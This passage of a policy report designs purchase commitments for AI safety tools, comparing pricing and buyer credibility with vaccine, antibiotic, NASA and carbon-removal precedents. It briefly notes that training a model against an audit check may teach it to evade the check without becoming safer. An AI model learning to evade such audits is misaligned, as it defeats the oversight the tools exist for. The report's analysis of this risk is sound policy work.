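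If developers adopt a kind of model that works on entirely different principles, porting the tool to it could amount to inventing a new tool. The contract could cap the cost of a port and let the supplier decline any port that would exceed the cap, with the verifier deciding whether it really would.

### Updating the specification through a panel

Some changes need judgement, and a buyer can't credibly judge changes that affect how much it owes. Neither Gavi's arrangement nor Frontier's would quite suit a safety fund. Gavi's standard could only be relaxed, so a fund with the same rule would be stuck with a test that had become too easy. Frontier's contracts allow stricter measurement only with Frontier's approval, which gives the buyer a say in a change that could reduce what it owes.

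A panel for safety tools could have more power over future contracts than over existing ones. It could tighten the standard for suppliers that had not yet signed. Those that had signed could choose between the old and new standards until a fixed date. The panel could still correct clear errors for everyone, such as a scoring fault that let a useless tool pass. Its members would need fixed terms and fees that didn't depend on their decisions, and neither the donors nor the suppliers should be able to remove them.

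Occasionally the whole specification will be obsolete, and making a supplier finish a tool that nobody wants would be wasteful. The panel could then end the contract and have the buyer pay the supplier a termination fee. In the example above, suppose the supplier receives its $60 million development cost whenever it has a working tool that the panel rules obsolete. The break-even price falls from $170 million to $155 million, and an honest buyer's average gain is still $12 million. A buyer that persuaded the panel to reject a good tool would keep $95 million instead of $170 million.

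The donors can weaken the temptation further by giving up any claim to the unspent money. If a rejected supplier's share stays in escrow for the next safety tool, the donors save nothing by rejecting anyone. They might still prefer another supplier or a more fashionable product, so the panel would have to remain independent of them.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a bad specification can bind the buyer, without anyone having to rule that it is bad. Suppliers know the expiry date before they sign, so they can account for it in their price. The buyer could still delay access or tests until the commitment expires, so the contract should extend the deadline by the length of any delay that the supplier didn't cause. A tool submitted before the deadline should be tested even if the result comes later.

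The right length for the commitment depends on what the buyer wants to attract. Eighteen months might be enough for a firm that already has a working method and needs to turn it into a product for auditors. A new approach to interpretability could take four or five years, and a short deadline would exclude it, just as Britain's timetable excluded a chip company that had not yet started.

A series of short commitments, each with a new specification, avoids some of this difficulty. Britain has a similar plan. After the first contracts, it plans to spend £250 million on more specialised chips for a second phase due in the 2029–30 financial year. But the department has said it will adapt the machine's requirements as the technology advances, and it has not yet committed to buying anything in that phase. A chip designer starting today can hope to compete for the £250 million, but has no purchase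 contract to help it get a loan.

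## Antibiotic subscriptions and how to price a safety tool

Gavi paid by the dose and Frontier pays by the ton, but a safety tool has no equally obvious unit. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had a related problem with new antibiotics, which do the most good when doctors rarely use them. Since July 2022, it has paid two drug companies a fixed annual fee regardless of how much of their product its hospitals use.

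### Why payment by volume fails for antibiotics

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics that doctors use widely, so doctors save a new one for infections that older drugs can't cure. A company paid by the dose therefore earns little from a drug that was expensive to develop.

Suppose a new antibiotic must bring in £10 million a year in England to repay its development, and 500 patients a year need it. The company would have to charge £20,000 per patient, and hospitals on tight budgets might withhold the drug from people who needed it. At £2,000 per patient, the company would have to supply 5,000 patients, ten times as many as need it. Its sales staff would have good reason to promote this unnecessary use, which would hasten resistance.

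A fixed fee removes a company's reason to oversell. Under the current scheme, set out in NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, the company must also guarantee supply and stop linking its sales staff's pay to how much they sell.

Hospitals in the pilot still paid a confidential price for what they ordered, and NHS England subtracted those payments from the company's fee. The price had no effect on the company's normal income. *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*, a report by NICE, NHS England and DHSC on workshops held after the pilot, warns that the wrong price might still encourage doctors to prescribe too much or too little. It also notes that in a severe outbreak, a company might earn less than it would from ordinary sales.

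### How the NHS sets the fee

The pilot covered one drug from Pfizer and one from the Japanese company Shionogi. NICE, the agency that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to the NHS, estimated how many years of healthy life each would provide. It tried to include benefits to people who never take the drug. For example, an effective antibiotic makes surgery and chemotherapy safer and provides a backup if existing drugs stop working.

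At £20,000 per healthy year, both drugs were worth more than the £10 million a year that the NHS had set as its maximum. Officials had set this cap by taking published estimates of the total incentive companies need worldwide to make antibiotic development worthwhile, then calculating England's share from its share of the drug market. The gap between the cap and the estimated value gave the NHS some protection against errors in NICE's calculations, which depended heavily on expert judgement. Academics at the workshops thought it would take years of research to make such estimates reliable.

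The permanent scheme sets the fee with a simpler points system. A panel of experts scores each drug on 17 criteria, with the most weight on effectiveness and unmet need, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. The amounts below are for England only, since the other British nations set their own.

| Band | Share of maximum score | Fee per year | Total over three years | Total over 15 years |
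|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20 million | £60 million | £300 million |
| Critical | 70–79% | £15 million | £45 million | £225 million |
| Priority | 60–69% | £10 million | £30 million | £150 million |
| Important | 50–59% | £5 million | £15 million | £75 million |

The first contract lasts three years. The NHS can then extend it by up to three years at a time, to a maximum of 15 years, but plans to stop when the company loses its exclusive right to sell the drug. The maker of a breakthrough drug could earn £300 million, but its first contract covers only £60 million. The NHS can also move a drug to another band during the contract, or end the contract if it decides the drug no longer justifies a subscription. These powers let the NHS avoid paying for an obsolete drug, but they also expose the company to the hold-up problem.

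The bands also give a company near a boundary a strong reason to dispute its drug's score, because one percentage point can move the drug from £15 million a year to £20 million, a difference of £75 million over 15 years. A buyer of auditing tools would do better with a fee that rose smoothly with measured uplift, since an affordable test could easily be off by several points.

### Results so far

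The pilot showed that a health service can buy antibiotics this way, but it is still unknown whether companies will do more research as a result. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, called the effects uncertain because the UK is only 3% of the world antibiotic market, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government ‘a long way off’ from meeting targets to control AMR infections*. Britain's payments can have the intended effect only if other countries pay too. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, cites research which found that only the UK and Italy, among the G7 and EU countries, were paying their fair share.

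The second round is late. When NHS England invited bids in August 2024, it planned to start the contracts in April 2026 and estimated their total value at £1.896 billion over up to 16 years (NHS England, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*, 2024). In *Antimicrobials* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in June, the health minister Sharon Hodgson said that the NHS would probably award the contracts in November and that they would begin in the first quarter of 2027. The government's latest progress report, published on 4 December, also gives 2027 as the starting year, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026).

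The scheme is a less complete commitment than an AMC. It accepts only drugs that are already licensed or are expected to be within about a year, and NHS England reviews the criteria and the fees annually. A company that starts research today can hope for a similar offer when it finishes, but it has no contract guaranteeing one. People at the workshops warned that changing the criteria would penalise companies that had spent heavily on meeting the old ones. A subscription for a safety tool that doesn't exist yet would have to fix the specification and the fee before the supplier started work.

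### What to count when copies are free

Paying by volume works badly for software too. Once a supplier has built an auditing tool, using it on another model costs only some computing and the auditor's time. Suppose an audit costs $2,000 to run and is worth $50,000 to the public. If the supplier charges $100,000 per audit, the auditor won't run it, and the public loses a net benefit of $48,000. A donor could cover the charge, but then the supplier would profit even from useless audits, and could run the tool on a thousand nearly identical models overnight and bill for each.

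A handful of AI companies may also be the only customers. If there are five and one refuses, the supplier loses a fifth of its market, and each company knows how much its decision matters. If the supplier publishes the tool, anyone can use it without paying, and nobody can count how often they do.

Heavy use might also make a tool less effective, as it does with antibiotics. If a developer keeps training a model until it passes a particular check, the model may learn to evade the check without becoming safer. Auditors would then want to reserve the tool for finished models, but a supplier paid per use would earn most by selling it to developers for use throughout training.

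A contract could pay for any of four units.

| Unit | What it encourages the supplier to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for one laboratory | Persuade more laboratories to adopt the tool | A few customers control all the income |
| Model audited | Make the tool convenient for auditors | Rewards unnecessary audits |
| Year of access | Keep the tool working, if the fee depends on retests | The buyer may pay for a tool nobody uses |
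| Public release | Finish the tool and document it | Gives no reason to maintain it |

Paying per model audited also requires defining what counts as a model. A developer may save hundreds of versions during training and release several that differ only slightly. The contract could count each major public release once, but the supplier would then earn nothing for auditing internal versions, where an early warning might be most useful.

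A year of access avoids this difficulty because auditors can use the tool as often as they like. Public release also allows unlimited use and reaches people the supplier has never heard of, including university researchers. But it also lets developers train against the tool and saboteurs study it. A compromise is to make the tool free to approved auditors without publishing it.

Paying per model makes more sense for unlearning, because the supplier has to repeat the work on each model. A buyer could pay for a reusable data filter the same way it would pay for an auditing tool.

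### The break-even price

Suppose an auditing tool costs $20 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working. A risk-neutral supplier, meaning one that cares only about its average result, needs a promise of $80 million to break even, because a 25% chance of $80 million averages out to $20 million. A small company that couldn't survive losing $20 million would want more than $80 million.

If the buyer spreads the $80 million evenly over five years, the payments of $16 million a year are too small. Later payments are worth less to the supplier because it could have invested money received today. At a discount rate of 10%, the five payments are worth only $60.7 million on the day the tool passes its test, and the supplier would lose $4.8 million on average.

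For a lump sum P, a discount rate r and n annual payments, the equivalent yearly fee is

P × r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ].

This gives about $21.1 million a year, or $105.5 million in total. The formula assumes the first payment arrives a year after the tool passes. If payments came at the start of each year, $19.2 million a year would be enough.

Development time makes a bigger difference. The figures so far assume that the tool succeeds at the same time as the supplier spends the money. If the supplier spent its $20 million three years before the tool passed, it would need $106.5 million on success, or $28.1 million a year for five years. A buyer who ignored this delay would set the fee a quarter too low.

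Spreading the payments also costs the buyer more if its own money earns a low return. If the buyer's escrow account earns 5% a year, five payments of $21.1 million cost the equivalent of $91.4 million today, $11.4 million more than a single payment. In return, the buyer can withhold later payments if the tool stops working. If maintenance matters less, the buyer should pay most of the money at once.

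### When a second supplier enters

A second supplier raises the price the buyer has to promise, because each firm might succeed and still lose the race. Suppose two firms each spend $20 million and each has a 25% chance of building the tool. The buyer pays only the first to finish, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. A firm's chance of being paid is then

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 × ½ = 21.9%.

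Each firm needs a promise of $91.4 million to break even. If the price stayed at $80 million, each would lose $2.5 million on average. A firm that expected competition might therefore stay out, and if both did, the buyer would get nothing.

The calculation assumes that one firm's success doesn't depend on the other's. If both rely on the same scientific idea, they may succeed or fail together, which is much worse for the buyer.

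| Suppliers | Price on success | Equivalent yearly fee | Chance the buyer gets a tool | Buyer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $80.0 million | $21.1 million | 25% | $20 million |
| Two with independent chances | $91.4 million | $24.1 million | 44% | $40 million |
| Two that succeed or fail together | $160.0 million | $42.2 million | 25% | $40 million |

If the two firms' chances are independent, the second firm adds almost 19 percentage points to the chance of success for another $20 million. This is worthwhile if the buyer values the tool at more than about $107 million. In the last row, the buyer spends the extra $20 million without raising the chance of success. A fund that wants competition should therefore look for suppliers with different methods.

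The buyer could instead promise $80 million to every firm that succeeds. Its average cost would still be $40 million, and neither firm would have to worry about the other finishing first. But the buyer would need $160 million in escrow to cover the one-in-sixteen chance that both succeed, in which case it would own two tools that might find the same faults.

### Four ways to pay for the same tool

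The single-supplier tool also illustrates how the price structures divide the risk. Suppose auditors are expected to use it on 40 models a year for five years. For simplicity, the table leaves out development time and running costs. Under each structure, the supplier breaks even if auditors use the tool as much as expected.

| Structure | Payment | Who loses if development fails | Who loses if auditors rarely use the tool |
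|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up per use | $528,000 for each audit | Supplier | Supplier |
| Subscription | $21.1 million a year for five years | Supplier | Buyer |
| Milestones | $10 million for a prototype, then $56 million for the finished tool | Both | Buyer |
| Buyout | $80 million, after which the tool is free to use | Supplier | Buyer |

Under the top-up, the supplier's revenue depends on decisions it can't control. If auditors examined only ten models a year, perhaps because developers refused access, the supplier would earn $5.3 million a year instead of $21.1 million. It would then lose $15 million on average. A supplier that foresaw this would demand a higher top-up or decline the contract.

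The subscription moves that risk to the buyer, who pays $21.1 million even if nobody uses the tool. Extra audits don't raise the price, so the cost per audit falls from $528,000 at 40 audits a year to $106,000 at 200. A software supplier can also meet a sudden rise in demand cheaply, unlike a drug company in an outbreak.

A subscription removes the market test that Kremer and colleagues wanted the copayment to provide, because auditors' choices no longer affect the supplier's income. The buyer could restore part of that test with a mixed fee. Suppose 80% of the $21.1 million is fixed and the rest depends on use, at about $106,000 per audit. If auditors used the tool on only ten models a year, the supplier's income would fall by 15%, compared with 75% if the whole fee depended on use. The supplier would still earn more by building a tool auditors liked, but would lose much less if a developer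 refused.

### Milestones and NASA's cargo programme

Milestone payments help a supplier that can't finance the whole project. In the table, the prototype has a 60% chance of working, so the supplier expects $6 million from the first payment of $10 million. It also has a 25% chance of earning the second payment of $56 million, which adds the remaining $14 million. The buyer's average cost is still $20 million, but 35% of the time it pays $10 million for a prototype that never becomes a useful tool.

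NASA used this structure in its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, which helped companies develop spacecraft to supply the International Space Station. Clancy and colleagues explain that NASA had first given a contract to a single firm, Kistler Aerospace, but withdrew it after legal and procurement challenges and held an open competition. NASA set aside a fixed $500 million for the programme (Hackler, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, 2014). It agreed a price for each stage in advance and paid only when a company completed that stage (US Government Accountability Office, 2009).

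The companies also had to raise private money. In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, but it ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler 14 months later because the company hadn't raised enough. Orbital Sciences took its place in February 2008. SpaceX made its first delivery to the station in May 2012, and Orbital followed in September 2013. SpaceX completed 40 milestones and received $396 million (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*), an average of just under $10 million per milestone.

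NASA took a considerable risk. By the end of its 2008 financial year, it had spent $290.1 million on the programme, 95% of it on milestone payments, and the first delivery was still more than three years away. If both companies had failed then, NASA could have stopped future payments, but it would already have spent more than half of its original budget without getting a spacecraft.

The milestones helped pay for development, and separate cargo contracts gave the companies a customer and so another reason to continue. NASA awarded these contracts to SpaceX and Orbital Sciences in December 2008, while both were still developing their vehicles, as *NASA Taps SpaceX, Orbital Sciences to Haul Cargo to Space Station* describes. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told Hackler that without NASA the company would probably be "limping along". It is hard to tell how much of the success came from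 the payment structure, since NASA also gave technical advice and no similar programme ran without milestones.

Interpretability milestones would be harder to choose. Engineers can see whether an engine fires, but a tool may do well on planted behaviours and still fail to explain natural ones, as the CHIVE experiments showed. A start-up could collect every early payment and never produce a tool that helps auditors. The buyer could limit this risk by holding back most of the money until the tool passes the final test, and by choosing early milestones that would be useful even if the tool failed, such as a well-documented set of test models.

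### Buying the tool outright

Under a buyout agreed before development starts, the supplier gets $80 million when its tool passes, and auditors can then use it for free. This suits software well because the price covers the cost of invention, and no later charge discourages use. But once paid, the supplier has no financial reason to repair the tool or adapt it to new models.

The buyer can cover maintenance with a separate contract. Other firms can bid on it if the supplier hands over the source code and the training data. If the supplier hands over only a finished program, it will be the sole bidder and can charge a high price, leaving the buyer with a hold-up problem of its own. The buyout contract should therefore list everything another team would need to rebuild the tool, and the verifier should check that a second team can rebuild it before the buyer pays in full.

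### When development gets cheaper

A fixed price can become far too high if AI agents take over much of the development work. Suppose the buyer promises one named supplier $80 million, and agents then cut the development cost from $20 million to $10 million. At a 25% chance of success, $40 million would now be enough. If the agents also raised the chance of success to 50%, $20 million would be enough.

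An open commitment puts some of this excess to use. With the price still at $80 million and each attempt costing $10 million, other firms would have reason to enter. If each has an independent 25% chance of success and the buyer pays one winner, up to six firms can enter and at least break even on average. Together they have an 82% chance of producing the tool, compared with 25% for one firm. The named supplier would instead keep the saving as profit.

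Six attempts may be more than the buyer needs, because the sixth firm spends $10 million and raises the chance of success by only six percentage points. Firms that all rely on the same AI agents may also make the same mistakes, so their chances of success might not be independent.

Suppliers may also delay the work if they expect development to become cheaper. A supplier that starts now under the $80 million promise breaks even on average. If it expects costs to halve within a year, it can wait and make an average profit of $10 million, provided no rival finishes first. The fixed price may therefore delay a tool that the buyer needs soon.

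A schedule of falling prices would discourage waiting. The buyer might pay $80 million for a tool delivered within two years, $68 million in the third year and $58 million in the fourth, a drop of 15% each year. Suppliers would know these terms before starting, so the buyer couldn't use them to force down the price later. But the buyer would have to guess how quickly development costs will fall. With a 25% chance of success, a supplier promised $58 million can expect only $14.5 million on average. If development still cost $18 million, no supplier would start a tool due in the fourth year.

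The buyer could find out more about costs by starting with a low offer and raising it until someone accepts. It might open at $40 million and add $5 million every three months. A firm that waited for a better price would risk losing the contract to another, so competition would reveal roughly how much the work costs. This would fail with only one capable supplier, because that supplier could wait for the highest price.

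Tying the price to the supplier's actual costs would remove its reason to save, though it might look fairer. If the price were always four times the development cost, a supplier that used agents to halve its spending would also halve its payment. If the two sides instead split the savings equally, a fall in costs from $20 million to $10 million would reduce the price from $80 million to $60 million. The supplier would make $5 million on average, and the buyer would save $20 million whenever the tool worked. But the verifier would have to audit the supplier's accounts, and a company that works on several products could shift costs from one to another.

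For most tools it would be simpler to keep the price fixed for suppliers that have already signed and set a new price only for later ones. The buyer would sometimes overpay for a tool that turned out to be cheap. Maintenance is easier to reprice because it recurs. The buyer could put it out to tender every year or two, and if agents made the work cheaper, competing firms would have to lower their bids.

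## Microsoft's pause in carbon-removal buying and who could credibly buy safety tools

A price agreed in advance is worth little to a supplier if the buyer may lose interest before the product is ready. Carbon-removal companies faced that possibility in April 2026, when Microsoft, by far their largest customer, told some of them it was pausing new purchases.

### How much of the market one company held

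Microsoft aims to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Estimates of its share of carbon-removal purchases depend on the period and on what counts as removal. ESG Dive reports figures from CDR.fyi, which tracks only durable removal and so excludes most forestry and soil projects. The research company BloombergNEF has a higher estimate for 2025, according to *Microsoft staff tell carbon removal projects that deals paused*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald.

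| What the estimate covers | Estimate by | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in 2025 | BloombergNEF | 96% |
| Durable purchases in 2025 | CDR.fyi | 87% |
| Durable purchases, January to March 2026 | CDR.fyi | 56% |
| All durable removal under contract by 13 April 2026 | CDR.fyi | 78.5% |

Frontier's buyers came second on the last measure, with 4%.

The climate news site Heatmap first reported the pause on 10 April. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft employees had phoned project developers about it. In one call they gave financial reasons, and one of Bloomberg's sources said the buying might restart. Four other developers with Microsoft contracts told Bloomberg they hadn't heard of any pause.

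Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, replied that "our carbon removal program has not ended", but that the company might "adjust the pace or volume" of its purchases, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft rejects speculation it's axing its carbon business*. Microsoft declined to tell ESG Dive whether it had already done so. The statement doesn't contradict the reports of a pause, since a programme can keep taking delivery of old orders without placing new ones.

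### Signed contracts and expected purchases

Microsoft's existing carbon-removal orders are very large. Its *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) lists contracts with more than 60 projects for over 78 million tons, more than half from forests and soils. According to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* (2026), existing agreements should bring projects billions of dollars over the next several years, even if Microsoft signs no new ones.

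The calls mostly concerned deals that Microsoft hadn't signed. Employees told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Those developers may have spent months preparing, but they had no contract to enforce. At least one other developer was advised to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to end it.

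A signed contract gives a developer better but incomplete protection. Microsoft says in its portfolio update that it often signs two to five years before a project starts operating, and that some contracts end early because the project can't raise money or overcome a development problem. A pause can make such early endings more likely. If a developer was relying on a second Microsoft contract to finance its plant, losing the second could also end the first.

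### What has happened since April

Microsoft kept buying, but far less. In May it agreed to buy 650,000 tons of carbon removal from BioCirc, according to *Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%* (2026). In June it ordered 36,920 tons from Alt Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland in India, and it can buy more if the first deliveries go well (ESG Today, *Microsoft Signs ERW Carbon Removal Deal in India with Alt Carbon*).

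By mid-July, Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tons in 2026, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025. Total sales fell by 66% to 18 million tons, according to BloombergNEF figures in ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* (2026). These numbers imply that Microsoft's purchases fell by roughly 34 million tons, while all other buyers together bought about 10 million tons in each period. The percentages are too rounded to show whether the other buyers' total rose or fell slightly, but those buyers clearly didn't make up for Microsoft's reduction.

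A more hopeful sign is that purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier's members grew by 151% a year between 2021 and 2025, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026). But that period ended before the pause, so the growth figure can't show how the market coped. Rink's delivery figures are more informative. Those other buyers account for only 17% of the tons under contract but 90% of the tons delivered. Many companies will buy removal that is available soon, but the market for removal from unbuilt plants, which is the kind of demand advance commitments exist to create, depended mainly on one customer.

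Some large companies are still signing contracts. BusinessGreen's *Google inks its 'largest ever' carbon and methane removal deal* (2026) describes an agreement with Terradot in Brazil, announced in September, as Google's biggest of this kind. Microsoft is supporting the industry without buying from it. In August the Norwegian engineering company Aker Solutions (2026) announced an agreement with Microsoft to help other developers prepare projects for investors.

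Two explanations for the pause matter to anyone designing a purchase commitment. ESG Post attributes the cut to Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure, which competed with carbon removal for money and also helped raise the company's emissions by 25% in a year. Taiwan's Central News Agency, in *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), reports Microsoft as saying that its earlier purchases may already be enough to meet its targets. Both explanations may be true, and neither concerns the suppliers' performance.

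### What makes a buyer credible

A supplier of safety tools would want to know five things about a buyer before investing. The table applies them to Microsoft's carbon buying.

| Condition | Did Microsoft meet it? |
|---|---|
| It has set the money aside | Apparently not, since the purchases competed with other spending |
| It has signed a binding contract | Yes for existing orders, no for expected ones |
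| Its motive will outlast a budget cycle | Partly, since the 2030 target remains but may need few new purchases |
| It can judge the technology | Yes, it has investigated roughly 200 projects |
| It gains nothing from a wrong verdict | Partly, since outside verifiers check the tons but Microsoft wants credits to count |

The last condition covers both failing a product that should pass and passing one that should fail. A buyer has a reason to want a failing verdict if it saves money when a product fails, and a lenient one if it has publicly promised results or needs a certificate for its own purposes.

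Any buyer can sign a contract, so the candidates for a safety commitment differ mainly on the other four conditions.

| Buyer | Money set aside | Lasting motive | Technical judgement | Neutral about the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI laboratory | Unlikely | Yes, for tools it wants itself | Strong | No |
| Several laboratories together | Possible | Depends on whether members can leave | Strong | Only if others run the fund |
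| Government | Often one budget at a time | Can change with ministers | Strong in a few countries | Not if it owns shares in the companies |
| Philanthropic fund | Yes, once donors have cash | Usually strong | Has to be hired | Not if donors hold AI shares |
| Insurer | Has capital, but for claims | Only for losses it covers | Little experience so far | Mostly |
| Business customers | No | Weak unless they act together | Varies | Mostly |

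### AI laboratories

The AI laboratories understand safety tools best and control the models the tools have to work on. Some already fund external safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic is also one of Frontier's buyers.

A laboratory that was the only buyer would have much the same weakness as Microsoft. Carbon removal competed with AI infrastructure for Microsoft's money, and outside safety tools would compete with computing for a laboratory's money. The laboratory could also decide that its own staff had built something good enough. In either case, a supplier with no other customer could lose its whole market, however good its tool was.

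The laboratory's stake in the results is harder to deal with. Before the purchase, it can avoid both the price and the scrutiny by having the tool fail its test. Afterwards, it benefits if auditors use the tool leniently. Its incentives are better when its engineers want to use the tool privately to find faults, because a weak tool would waste their time.

The same conflict arises when a laboratory hires the auditor of its own model. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future profit from one laboratory, and a critical report would make the laboratory 40 percentage points less likely to renew the contract. The report then costs the auditor $2 million on average, even if nobody asks for changes to it. Tech Policy Press compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of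 fraud. According to the article, research on financial auditing has found that such incentives consistently push findings in management's favour.

### A pooled assessment fund

The article proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no laboratory hires its own. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The article puts this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year for each of the top companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

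An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would need good security and a record of testing AI systems, and would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference.

Such a fund could buy tools as well as audits. If five companies joined, it would collect between $50 million and $250 million a year. The auditing tool in the previous section would break even at a subscription fee of $21.1 million a year, which is between 8% and 42% of that. The people running the fund would know what its assessors needed, and the assessors would soon notice if a tool didn't help.

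But pooling removes only part of the conflict of interest. Although an auditor no longer depends on one laboratory's goodwill, all the contributors would still prefer mild audits and cheap tools. The article proposes that the fund take input from companies, which is sensible on questions of access and security, but companies shouldn't have a vote on which tools pass. The suggestion that the Frontier Model Forum should provide the first money is also somewhat awkward, because it is the laboratories' own industry body.

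A long contract is also risky because the fund's income could fall while the supplier's fee stays fixed. Contributions tied to members' capital spending fall when that spending does, and members might also leave. The fund should therefore sign long contracts only if it already holds the money to pay for them, or make departing members pay their share of contracts signed during their membership.

### Governments and their security institutes

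Governments supplied $1.45 billion of the $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine, and Britain has since bought AI chips in advance. In AI safety, however, governments have mainly given grants. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and now has more than £27 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes three kinds of support, none of which pays for a finished tool: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private venture funds.

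The project shows that governments, laboratories and charities can put money into the same fund. Its backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. But the fund is well short of the $80 million that one auditing tool might need.

Carbon180, a group that campaigns for carbon-removal funding, argues that public demand is more durable than demand from a single company. American carbon policy offers a test of that claim. According to Carbon180, the 2026 federal spending law includes roughly $116 million for carbon removal. Some of this pays for setting up a federal purchasing programme, which Carbon180's director, Erin Burns, says has more than $100 million in funding.

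That may prove right over decades, but one year's budget is weak evidence for it. Rink says Washington has restored money for a separate direct air capture hubs programme "despite federal volatility", which suggests that suppliers had reason to doubt federal support. The $116 million is also small beside what Microsoft stopped buying. At $370 a ton, the average price in Frontier's contracts, all of it would buy about 314,000 tons, less than half of the BioCirc order.

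A government can make itself more credible by paying the full sum to a trustee upfront, so that a later parliament or minister has no remaining payments to cancel. It should also separate the roles of buyer and judge. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to test an auditing tool, but if it also ran the purchase, its budget would depend on its verdict. A government would also have a financial stake in the verdict if it owned part of a toolmaker, as Britain does with two of its chip suppliers, or part of the laboratory under audit.

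### Philanthropic funders

The Center for Global Development (CGD) expects the AI boom to produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. It argues that donors can make promises that outlast annual budgets and elections, and can act before a crisis forces a government to. The Gates Foundation put only $50 million into the vaccine commitment, but CGD thinks such early money can bring in much larger sums from governments.

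In AI safety, philanthropists have mostly paid for research. For example, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds back the Alignment Project. Donors who fund this research have some of the judgement needed to write a specification, but running a purchase is different work.

Expected wealth is a poor basis for a binding promise, because fortunes made in AI usually begin as company shares, which could fall sharply in value before the owner sells. This would probably happen when AI labs were also short of money, so a commitment backed by both donors and labs would be less diversified than it looked. A supplier should count only the cash a donor has already handed over.

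Shares also give the donor a financial stake in what the tool finds. Suppose someone who holds $10 billion of shares in a laboratory promises $80 million for an auditing tool. If the tool found a fault that delayed a launch and the share price fell by 1%, the donor would lose $100 million, more than the price of the tool. Outsiders can't be sure that a donor wants such a fault found, though most donors presumably do, so the donor should have no say over the test, the choice of verifier or the publication of results.

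### Insurers and business customers

An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that insurers could offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo independent assessments. Inspection has grown out of insurance before. The article recounts that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the first of the organisations now known as TÜV, which test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

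An insurer has an unusually good reason to want a correct verdict. If a tool misses a fault, the insurer may have to pay the claim, and if the tool raises false alarms, the insurer loses customers. But it cares only about losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a policy covers $500 million, and better auditing would reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, the public would gain $500 million a year, but the insurer would save only $500,000.

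Insurers would therefore pay for tools that find common, moderately expensive faults, but would pay far too little for tools that prevent catastrophes. Tech Policy Press also warns that AI risks may strike many places at once, which makes them hard to insure, and that the incentive depends on strong liability laws. For now, insurers are better placed to use safety tools than to fund them.

Large companies that use AI models also want those models to be reliable, and few would gain from a test that passes a model that should fail. But each company can wait for the others to pay. Suppose 200 companies would each gain $1 million from a tool that costs $80 million. Together they would gain $200 million, but no single company would buy it.

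A conditional pledge could get round this. Each company would promise $500,000, binding only if at least 160 companies signed. Every signatory would still gain $500,000 overall. Some of the remaining 40 would benefit for free, and organising 160 legal departments would be slow, but Frontier has shown on a smaller scale that companies from different industries can buy together. Cloud companies are less neutral than other customers. Amazon Web Services, for example, contributes computing to the Alignment Project but also earns money when people use AI.

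### Escrow and trustees

No candidate buyer meets every condition on its own. A philanthropic fund comes closest, if it has cash, hires technical staff and lets others decide whether a tool qualifies. Legal arrangements can make up for some of the remaining weaknesses.

In escrow, the buyer hands the money to a third party, which pays the supplier when the verifier certifies the product. The buyer can't block the payment, and gets the money back only if the commitment expires without a winner. The World Bank was the trustee for the vaccine commitment. But a trustee can protect only the money donors have promised it, and most of the spending on those vaccines was to come from Gavi's ordinary budget.

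Whether full escrow is worth its cost depends on how much the supplier distrusts the buyer. The tool from the previous section costs $20 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working, so its supplier needs a promise of $80 million to break even, ignoring the supplier's own cost of waiting. If the supplier thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will back out, it needs $100 million. By removing that doubt, escrow saves an honest buyer $20 million if the tool works, or $5 million on average.

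But suppose the escrow account earns 5% a year and the buyer could have earned 8% elsewhere. Locking up $80 million for three years then costs the buyer about $7 million. On these figures, escrow pays for itself only if the supplier thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that the buyer will break its commitment.

That threshold is probably too high for a real start-up. The calculation assumes a supplier that cares only about average outcomes and can finance itself, but a small company without secure income may find no lender. Microsoft (2026) says that developers can use its long contracts to raise project finance because Microsoft is a creditworthy buyer. A new fund has no credit record, so it has to hold cash in an account instead.

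### Termination fees and separate obligations

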